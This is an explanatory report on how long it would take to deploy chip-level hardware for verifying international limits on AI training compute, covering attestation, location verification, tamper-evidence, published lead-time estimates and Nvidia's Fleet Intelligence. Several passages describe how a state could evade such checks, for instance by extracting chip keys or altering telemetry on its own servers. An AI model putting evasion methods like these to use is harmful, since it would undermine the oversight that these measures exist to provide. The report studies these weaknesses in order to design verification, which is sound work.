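# How long it would take to deploy hardware that verifies agreements on AI compute

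## What would verification hardware check, and what makes up its lead time?

Verification hardware for AI is equipment, inside AI chips or attached to them, that lets one government check how another uses its computing power. Researchers have proposed it for a situation in which two rival states agree to limit large AI training runs, but neither accepts the other's word that it is complying. Both might prefer that both hold back, but a state that holds back alone falls behind, so each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

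Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Proof of compliance can make cooperation possible. They cite as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals open to Washington and Moscow. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation with the tools that existed in 2025. Much of what is missing is hardware, which takes time to build.

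### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for AI work in data centers. Training creates a model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips, which use it to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A large training run needs a cluster of thousands of chips joined by fast cables, because the chips share one job and must keep exchanging updates to the weights.

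Verification proposals focus on chips because a chip is a physical object that has a location and draws power, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. States might want to verify, for example, that nobody starts a training run above a set number of operations without international approval, a rule from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state claims it is, and that the state does no undeclared large-scale computing in either known or hidden data centers. "Large-scale" here means thousands of AI chips running for several months.

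A verifier who accounts for 99 percent of a state's AI chips could still miss a banned training run if the state owns a large enough fleet. Suppose an agreement sets the limit at 10^26 operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run that reaches the limit needs about 70 million chip-hours, or about nine and a half months on 10,000 chips. For a state with a million such chips, that is one percent of the fleet.

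The state would have to use the missing chips together, and if they sit in one building, the verifier may find it. But Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such training may require inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centers.

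### What a chip could report

Three mechanisms come up again and again in the proposals.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or workload. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. It uses the key to sign a measurement, such as a digital fingerprint of the firmware, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. Attestation can show that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not what chips that send no report are doing. It also can't be trusted once an owner extracts the private key.

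Location verification measures how long a chip takes to sign and return a challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Each server's measurement gives a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Indirect internet routes make the circles larger, and an owner can enlarge them further by slowing the replies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think regulators could handle slow replies by assuming the worst about the chip. They worry more about an owner who extracts the chip's private key and loads it onto another device in the permitted place. Location verification can show roughly where the device holding the key is, but not what it is computing.

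Usage logging keeps a tamper-resistant record of what, or how much, a chip has computed. The chip counts something that tracks its work, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory, and signs the totals. These totals can show that a data center did not have enough spare chip-hours for a banned run, but not whether the hours it used went into training, inference or a climate simulation. To tell these apart, a verifier needs richer records. It may also need to rerun samples of the declared work on a verification cluster, a small facility that both sides trust. The H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for logging against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and an operator can reach them through the firmware.

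None of these is much use alone. A log proves little unless attestation shows that it came from a genuine counter, and even perfect logs prove little if nobody knows how many chips exist. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore calls for an international register of powerful chips and for monitoring of the factories that make them.

Evidence can also come from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that record power use. Versions of both could be added to chips already in service. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

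### How hard the other side will try

A mechanism that stops a careless company may do nothing against an intelligence agency with a laboratory. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind getting caught. It also lays out stages for strengthening the hardware, which match the three settings fairly well.

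Firmware alone may be enough in a minimally adversarial setting, where attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A firmware update is the fastest route because it uses security features that the chip already has, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) similarly says that the H100's protections do not hold against someone with physical access. This is a problem for a compute agreement because the suspect is the user, who has the chips in its own building, and chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders.

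In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend heavily but still want to avoid getting caught. Tamper-evident hardware suits this case: interference leaves traces, and inspectors come and look for them. It does not have to stop the attack. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a condition from cryptography to explain why this can be enough. Cheating does not pay as long as

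p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain.

Inspectors can make p quite high with modest effort if the cheating has to be widespread. Suppose the state above has tampered with 10,000 of its million chips. An inspector who examines 300 chips chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If tampering leaves a visible trace only half the time, examining 600 chips gives the same odds. These odds hold only if the inspector chooses at random from the whole fleet.

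In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend heavily and do not care who finds out, so evidence of tampering does not deter them. The hardware has to be tamper-proof, able to withstand attacks without help from inspectors. For example, an enclosure could erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip when someone tries to open it.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a compute agreement would face attackers with the resources of a state, but this leaves open whether those attackers would mind being caught. Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is the right standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for evidence of cheating but cannot make cheating impossible. He reasons that a state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but cannot plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He is more concerned about a hidden flaw added during design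 or manufacturing, because it would spread through a whole production run.

This argument is persuasive for mechanisms that a cheat must defeat chip by chip, but less so for limits on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could carry training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

The larger difficulty is G. If a government believes that one secret training run will give it a decisive lead, no penalty may be big enough to satisfy the inequality, and a state that was cheating covertly can expel the inspectors and continue openly. An annual inspection could also find perfect evidence of the banned run too late to stop it, because the run in the example takes nine and a half months. Tamper-evident hardware is therefore suitable when both sides still want to keep the agreement and inspections are frequent enough to interrupt a violation.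 If either condition fails, the verifier needs hardware that is closer to tamper-proof.

### The stages of lead time

Lead time runs from the decision to build a mechanism until it covers enough chips for an agreement to rely on it. A working prototype comes early in that period.

The first step is to specify what the hardware will report, to whom, and which attacks it must withstand. Between rival states, this work is partly diplomatic. Neither state will accept a device that leaks its models or military data, or trust one that the other could have rigged, so both need a way to examine the design.

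The next step is design, which can range from writing new firmware to building a sealed enclosure or adding a new block of circuitry to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequately secured chips. Hired attackers then test the mechanism's security by trying to break it. CNAS wants substantial testing before anyone relies on on-chip mechanisms in more adversarial settings, and in an agreement between rivals, each side would presumably insist on using its own testing team.

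Manufacture of a new chip begins at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. In the last stage, the hardware spreads through the installed fleet (all the AI chips in service). New chips have to replace old ones, or technicians have to fit devices to the old ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that factories meanwhile keep making chips without the mechanisms, so delay adds to the chips that are hardest to govern.

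Adding up these stages would overstate the total lead time, because several can overlap. Engineers can build prototypes while diplomats negotiate the specification. Attackers can start on existing hardware immediately, and CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's chips. New chips go into service as they leave the factory, so they spread while manufacturing continues. The decision to build can also come before any agreement. CNAS notes that governments could require the features in new chips and leave them unused until needed.

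Other steps must happen in order. For example, chips must be manufactured before they can be deployed. Continuing to test after tape-out is risky because, although engineers can patch a flaw in firmware, a flaw in the circuitry may require a new version of the chip, and thousands of faulty chips may be in service by then.

The adversary assumed decides which of the stages take long:

| Protection | What engineers must make | What testers must establish | How it spreads |
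|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware alone | New software for existing security features | Attackers without laboratory equipment cannot get around it | Updates to chips that have those features |
| Tamper-evident hardware with inspections | Seals, enclosures or external devices, perhaps new chips | Skilled attackers cannot avoid leaving traces | Installation, plus trained inspectors with access |
| Tamper-proof hardware | Hardened enclosures or a new chip generation | Attackers with a state's resources fail even when they do not hide | Replacement of older chips, or enclosures fitted to them |

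*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that technicians could add to existing chips and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf components. This would shorten design and manufacture, but the system depends on guards, access controls and inspections inside the other state's data centers. A government may find it harder to agree to those measures than to build a new chip.

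Coverage, the share of the fleet's computing power that the mechanism can verify, matters just as much. States that only want early warning of a very large run might accept a mechanism on most of their chips. States that want to rule out a run of 10^26 operations would, in the example above, need more than 99 percent coverage, or some other way to keep the remaining chips idle. The last few percent include the oldest chips, the smallest sites and any chips the owner wants to hide. A lead time is therefore hard to use without a stated adversary and coverage figure. "Two years" could be the time needed to update the firmware on cooperative companies' newest chips, or the time until the first tamper-proof chip leaves the factory, with the whole fleet still to replace.

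These years matter because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The start and end points of takeoff differ between models, and so does how much time states would have.

The hardware will be ready at the decision date plus the lead time. If that is before takeoff starts, states can rely on the hardware from the beginning. If it is during the takeoff, they must get through the first part with inspectors and partial coverage, while the gain from cheating is probably rising. If it is after the takeoff ends, the hardware comes too late to help govern it. Which case holds depends on the adversary and the level of coverage.

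## How long do published estimates say it would take?

Published estimates of lead time range from one to twelve years. All of them are expert judgments, because nobody has yet built verification hardware strong enough for a compute agreement and deployed it across a fleet. Some estimate the time until engineers have a secure design, and others the time until verifiable chips have replaced most of the old ones.

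### The estimates

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware against tampering, which is the hard part of development. Later authors rely on this estimate more than any other. CNAS thought that existing chips already had much of what on-chip mechanisms need, and that firms could probably fill the gaps with moderate effort. The estimate doesn't include the time to get the hardware into data centers. For development and deployment together, CNAS offered only a loose guess of months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

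In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that it would take one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to chips or servers already in use. They estimated that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to deploy them across the fleet.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that deploying flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) built into AI chips or their circuit boards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. In a flexHEG, an auditable processor monitors the AI chip, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The estimate allows one to four years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years, counted from the launch of the new generation, for older chips to stop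 being useful for frontier AI development.

Firmware would be much faster. Petrie estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that a firmware system for licensing chips would take about three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. But such a system is only as strong as the security already on the chip.

Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked. They rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today, but say they could be verifiable after five years of serious work. Because they chose to look five years ahead, that figure is better read as a rough upper limit than as a forecast of when the work would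 finish.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives the longest estimate. It estimates that tamper-proof chips would take six to 12 years from early 2026, and that tamper-evident devices that technicians fit to existing chips would take three to eight. In April 2026, Ansari estimated six to eight years or more for the mechanisms he thinks a treaty would need most.

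| Source and date | Mechanism | Adversary | Clock starts when | "Done" means | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Tamper-evident and tamper-proof security for on-chip mechanisms | Well-resourced attackers with physical access | Leading firms begin work | Firms have developed the security | 1.5–4 |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Secure processor and enclosure added to existing hardware | States | Governments strongly want it | The mechanism is in place, at unspecified coverage | 1–3 |
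| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | New chips with stronger security | States | Governments strongly want it | New chips have filled the fleet | 2–5 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG built into the chip or board | Covert or open attackers | A manufacturer begins active work | Older chips are no longer useful at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Hardware in data centers, plus a jointly verified data center | States | Serious effort begins | States can verify data-center rules at scale | "A few", 5 at most |
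| A flexHEG report, as cited in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | FlexHEG parts fitted to existing chips | Unspecified | Unspecified | Deployment, if integration goes smoothly | 2–4 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from early 2026 | Tamper-evident devices fitted to existing chips | Covert attackers, with inspections | Money and chipmakers' cooperation are available | Wide deployment | 3–8 |
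| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from early 2026 | Tamper-proof chips | States | Money and chipmakers' cooperation are available | New chips have replaced old ones at major data centers | 6–12 |
| Ansari, April 2026 | On-chip metering and other treaty mechanisms | States, with tamper-evidence as the standard | Development begins | "Sufficiently widespread" deployment | 6–8 or more |

### Why the totals differ

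The estimates for development are fairly similar. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years to secure the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne estimated one to four years to change all the leading designs. Most of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart think new chips could be designed, built and in service across the fleet within two years if all goes well. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the older chips would take at least 2.7 years to lose their usefulness after the new generation launches. Even if design took no time, their replacement stage would therefore end later than Scher and Thiergart's entire fast case.

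Different assumptions about political will explain much of this gap. Petrie and Aarne extrapolate from the ordinary market, in which companies keep buying newer chips until the old ones no longer matter much. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want the hardware, and for their estimates of individual mechanisms they compare this will to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Under that kind of pressure, a government could order companies to switch off old chips years before they became obsolete. Scher and Thiergart also assume that it would be easy to find the thousands of people that many of the mechanisms would require, and they call their assumptions very optimistic.

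The estimates also differ in their endpoints. Petrie and Aarne count the time until older chips no longer help anyone compete at the frontier, but those chips would still work. That is a problem for an agreement that caps training runs, because a cheater needs enough chips more than it needs competitive ones. In the earlier example, one percent of a fleet of a million chips was enough for a banned run. To rule that out, someone would have to scrap the older chips, fit them with verification devices or keep monitoring them, and the 3.7 to 7.9 years include none of that work.

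The replacement stage in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* has a similar weakness. Its author starts from a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow by 65 percent a year. At that rate, factories would need

ln 2 / ln 1.65 ≈ 1.4 years

to add as much computing power as already exists. The author then stretches this to three to five years, to allow for slower production, delivery and installation, so more than half of the figure is a judgment about friction. And when new chips merely match the old stock, they make up half of the fleet, unless the owners have retired the old ones.

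Published estimates differ on how much time stronger tamper resistance adds. The post's author estimates three to eight years if inspectors can look for signs of tampering, and six to 12 if the chips must resist a state by themselves. Most of that difference is development time, which is one to four years for the tamper-evident devices and three to seven for the tamper-proof chips. Fitting devices to existing chips instead of replacing the chips saves about another year. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for both tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips, although they rate the tamper-proof kind as harder to achieve.

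The estimates also start from different points. Petrie and Aarne count from when a manufacturer is already working on the problem. The post's author thinks a full effort would probably wait until governments had drafted their policies, and adds about a year for this. In late 2024 flexHEG projects received around $4 million and researchers demonstrated an early prototype, but the author found no active flexHEG projects at the time of writing. A few startups were working on components such as tamper-detecting enclosures. For a flexHEG built into a chip, the period estimated in the table may not have started yet.

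Petrie and Aarne's design goal was to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might still be developing AI on the same hardware after that. The built-in version could have met this goal only if the design work went quickly. If every leading manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the report appeared, the one to four years of design changes would have ended between 2026 and 2029. Even in the fastest case, older chips would have stayed useful at the frontier until late 2028, which is a strong reason to look for parts that technicians can add to chips after manufacture.

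Several of these totals are sums of ranges. The post's total is six years only if development and replacement both go as fast as the author thinks possible, and 12 years only if both go slowly. Outcomes near the middle are more likely if the two stages are at all independent, but nobody has attached probabilities to the ranges. The author stresses that the ranges show what is feasible rather than what is likely. The author also gives about even odds that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on the market before 2030, or about 15 percent if governments don't push for it.

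### What the CNAS range covers

The two estimates that build on CNAS take different numbers from it. Ansari cites CNAS for 18 months to four years of development, followed by four years of deployment. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites a CNAS table for four to eight years of technical development for fully tamper-proof hardware. The post then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds three to five years for replacing old chips, for a total of six to 12 years.

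These can't both describe the same job. If tamper-proofing takes at most four years to develop, it doesn't take four to eight.

One possible explanation is that the larger range already includes deployment. Four years of development plus Ansari's four years of deployment make eight, which matches the upper end. If so, the post counts deployment twice, and its total should be closer to three to seven years. But the lower end doesn't fit, since 18 months plus four years is five and a half years, not four.

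The ranges more likely describe different standards of security. According to the post's author, the table separates minimal solutions from ideal ones. The CNAS summary gives 18 months to four years for "adequate" security, and its staged plan has firms first make chips tamper-evident and then work toward full tamper-proofing over later generations. On this reading, four years is the outer limit for hardware that is good enough to use with inspections, and a chip that could resist a state without inspections might take up to eight. The summary's wording does not fully support this reading, because it mentions tamper-proofing together with tamper-evidence when it gives the shorter range. The range of 18 months to four years is therefore safer to quote, for development only, and the range of six to 12 years should be given less weight.

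The estimate of two to four years for retrofitted flexHEG parts is also weakly supported. The post attributes it to a flexHEG report, on the condition that integration goes smoothly. Petrie and Aarne argue that retrofitting would shorten the wait and reduce dependence on chip designers, but where they compare it with built-in hardware, they give a number of years only for the built-in version. This second-hand figure makes up about half of the post's three to eight years for tamper-evident retrofits. The rest is one to four years of development, which the author again takes from CNAS.

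### How many independent opinions are there?

These estimates represent fewer separate opinions than a reader might think. They can look like the views of half a dozen groups, most of which expect deployment to take several years.

Ansari's total of six to eight years or more is the CNAS development range plus a deployment period that he attributes to CNAS. The exact sum is five and a half to eight years. His total adds no new evidence about how long the work takes. The development times in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also add none, except for the year that its author subtracts, which the author describes as quite uncertain.

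Several of the reports also share authors. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024). Aarne then wrote the flexHEG estimate with Petrie, so the close agreement between those two development ranges does little to confirm either one. The report by Harack and colleagues has many authors, including Aarne and Scher. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report for most of their entries on chip security and thank Petrie, Harack and Withers for discussion or feedback.

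Few people have studied the question, and they naturally read and consult one another. So if CNAS was too optimistic about tamper-proofing in 2024, much of the later literature probably repeats the mistake. None of the estimates comes from a company that designs AI chips, though those companies know best how long their own engineering takes.

The best-supported estimate is probably Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall behind. They base it on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of how much computing power each generation of Nvidia chips contributes. The figure is still a projection, and they warn that the wait would be longer if the industry added computing power more slowly.

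The development times are based on much less evidence. Petrie and Aarne call theirs a rough estimate and point out that Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Scher and Thiergart describe their estimates for individual mechanisms as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. Their figures for similar hardware also vary somewhat: one to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips, two to five years for the main flexHEG design, which inspectors could also add to existing chips, and less than two years to design and test one version. These figures may be compatible, since they cover slightly different tasks, but a reader could take any one of them as MIRI's single estimate for a retrofit.

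### How ready is each mechanism?

Ansari avoids some of these problems by also assessing how developed each mechanism is. Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, grouped the proposals into 20 mechanisms and placed them on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because they have both an easy version and a harder one.

| Rating | What it requires | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
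| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud providers' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Engineering, but no fundamental research | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location verification by software; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial security; limits on networks between chips, imposed from outside; controls on the chipmaking supply chain |
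| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering of operations; workload attestation; proof-of-training; flexHEG-based claims; attestation that resists states; tamper-resistant location verification; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear path to implementation | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several governments; limits on networking built into chips |

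Ansari rates attestation, location verification and workload classification each one level lower when they must withstand determined evasion or tampering than in ordinary or cooperative use.

Ansari then asks which mechanisms suit four settings: domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty with a verification body, and voluntary action by industry. Because domestic regulators have legal authority over companies, they can do much with mechanisms that exist or nearly exist. For the treaty, he names six core mechanisms: on-chip metering, proof-of-training (records that let a verifier check how a developer trained a model), flexHEG-based claims, hardware off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain controls. Four of the six still need research and development. He concludes that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature.

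Inspectors could visit data centers today, and Ansari also gives high treaty ratings to power monitoring and chip registries, which are deployable or close to it. The immature mechanisms are mostly those that would measure, prove or restrict what the chips compute. Without them, verifiers could still count chips and monitor data centers, but they would have trouble telling a permitted workload from a banned one.

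Like the estimates in years, the ratings are one author's assessment of published work, without a formal survey of experts or an outside review. Ansari chose the more conservative rating where his sources disagreed, and he notes that secret or proprietary work may be further along. His definition of "requires R&D" also doesn't quite fit the flexHEG prototype demonstrated in 2024, although an early demonstration is still far from a device that has survived physical attacks.

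Ansari worries that governments will lose their leverage over AI chipmaking, which is a different deadline from takeoff. Governments can require new features in AI chips because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. He expects this leverage to weaken as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites, and estimates that it will last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Work that began when he published, in April 2026, and took six to eight years would finish between 2032 and 2034, so in the pessimistic case even the fastest work would finish only as the leverage ended. He wants governments to fund the immature mechanisms now and, in the meantime, to begin coordinating on chip registries, identity checks for cloud customers and common hardware security specifications.

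## What can software updates switch on in today's chips?

Software updates can make recent Nvidia chips prove their identity and show roughly where they are, because the chips already contain the keys and security circuits this requires. Writing such software takes months, but getting owners to install it takes longer. About a year after the first reports of Nvidia's own tracking tool, it covered a little over 100,000 of the millions of AI chips in service. Even if every owner installed the tool, its value as evidence between the United States and China would be limited because it belongs to an American company.

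### What recent Nvidia chips already contain

When an H100 starts up, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's digital signature, and it refuses to run firmware that doesn't. An owner therefore can't replace the firmware with a version that sends false reports unless they find a flaw in the check or attack the hardware. For the same reason, only Nvidia can add a new function to the firmware, so a government that wanted one would need the company's cooperation.

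Each chip also has the private key that attestation requires. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that James Petrie, whose licensing estimate appeared in the last section, has cited Nvidia's documentation as proof that the processors already contain the key needed for location tracking.

Confidential computing puts these keys to commercial use by protecting a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. For example, a bank that rents chips from a cloud provider can request an attestation that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, then send it encrypted records that the provider can't read. A compute agreement would instead use the same attestation to give outsiders information about the owner.

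Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was its first with confidential computing. On Hopper, the feature slows work that moves a lot of data on and off the chip, and it leaves traffic on the fast links between chips unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, and Nvidia claims it runs at nearly full speed with the feature on. Owners of large Blackwell clusters therefore have less reason to switch it off.

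Nvidia's location software depends on confidential computing. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia expected to offer the software first on Blackwell, which has stronger security and attestation features, and was exploring ways to support Hopper and the still older Ampere generation. A year later the software worked on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. However, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says it included cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

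Researchers have already demonstrated location verification using the H100's own attestation, so the gap is probably in Nvidia's product rather than the chip. Until Nvidia closes it, the tool's results for a Hopper chip presumably depend on data from a server the owner controls.

Software updates can't add a sealed enclosure or a missing circuit to any generation of chip. Those features need new hardware.

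### How a chip can show where it is

GPS doesn't work well for tracking AI chips. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, and they are easy to fake. Delay-based location verification uses the chip's network connection instead:

1. The verifier records the chip's public key and sets up a "landmark" server at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
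3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, the owner can't collect signed replies in advance and store them on a computer near the server.

The timing then limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel the distance twice. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within

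200 km/ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

of the server.

The earlier example, in which a 10-millisecond reply put the chip within 1,500 kilometers, assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. This assumption is safer when the owner is a state, because microwave links carry signals through the air at almost that speed. At that speed, a 5-millisecond reply only puts the chip within 750 kilometers.

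The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take indirect routes, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign. At fiber speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the radius. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time to get a smaller radius, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip look closer than it is.

Deliberate delay doesn't help a smuggler. Let d be the true distance, v the fastest speed at which the signal could travel, and w all the time lost to detours, queues, signing and deliberate stalling. The server measures

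T = 2d/v + w,

and calculates a maximum distance of

vT/2 = d + vw/2.

Since w can't be negative, this is never less than d. An owner can make the chip look as far away as they like by increasing w, but someone who has moved a chip from Malaysia to China needs it to look closer to Malaysia than it is. That leaves the stolen-key attack that O'Gara and colleagues worry about.

Catching smugglers doesn't require much precision. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest part of China where anyone is likely to build a large data center. If signals travel at fiber speed, a chip whose reply reaches a Singapore server within 19 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or farther away. If the verifier allows for microwave links, the limit is about 12 milliseconds. A chip in Malaysia with a good connection and fast signing can meet either limit.

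A compute agreement would need the method to be more precise. The verifier would have to know whether a Chinese company's chips are in the declared data center or in a hidden one 40 kilometers away, not just that they are in China. Timing over fiber can distinguish the two sites only if the reply arrives within 0.4 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign. This would probably require a landmark server at the data center, and both states would have to agree to put it there.

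The infrastructure is cheap compared with the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers have worked on the idea, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration ran on Google's existing cloud servers, so a verifier might not have to build all the landmarks. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, the infrastructure would cost little compared with one large AI cluster.

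### How fast Nvidia's own tracking tool spread

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives some evidence of how long deployment takes. In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an unreleased location feature in the preceding months. The feature would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and customers would choose whether to install it.

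Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available on May 11, 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN (NVIDIA, 2026). It promoted the product mainly as a way to find overheating, faulty or idle chips. The customer installs an agent on each server, a small program that sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers could inspect it.

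Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Use otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

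On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the tool from some neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in AI) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips by then. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It gave no timetable for the requirement and disclosed no penalties for providers that don't comply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

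Writing the software was evidently the quick part. Nvidia released the product five months after the first reports, though nobody outside the company knows when its engineers began. IAPS estimated that implementing location tracking could take as little as six months, and Petrie estimated three to six months for licensing firmware. It seems safe to estimate that software using existing security features would take less than a year.

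Adoption so far is weak evidence of how fast a mandatory update could spread, because Nvidia did not require anyone to use the tool for most of this period. If all 100,000 chips joined after the May release, the pace was about 180,000 chips a year, and reaching a million would take more than five years. But that pace mostly reflects how many customers wanted a new management tool. Operators of large data centers routinely update drivers and firmware, and a determined government could probably get an update onto most of the chips in its known data centers within months.

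Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the first version was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it and it could not disable a chip. Nvidia's new requirement puts pressure on companies that want to keep buying its chips, but much less on smugglers who already have them. TecnoAndroid points out that the figure of 100,000 doesn't measure how well the tool detects diverted chips. Nvidia also has not explained exactly how it will check locations during government audits.

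Besides location, the tool records power, temperature, memory bandwidth, utilization and the health of the links between chips, according to Nvidia. A verifier would use these signals, among others, to tell a large training run from other work, and could already build a rough usage log from them if the operator cooperated. A dishonest operator is in a good position to alter the data, because the tool's software agent runs on the operator's own server. Publishing the source code lets anyone see what the agent is meant to do, but it doesn't prove that a particular server runs an unmodified copy.

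### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require this kind of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, and a bipartisan group led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Companies with export licenses would also have to report credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with.

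In July 2025 two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. Some critics thought 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. That objection is weak if the mechanism needs only firmware and a key that the chips already have.

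The association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. By then Nvidia had presented Fleet Intelligence and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

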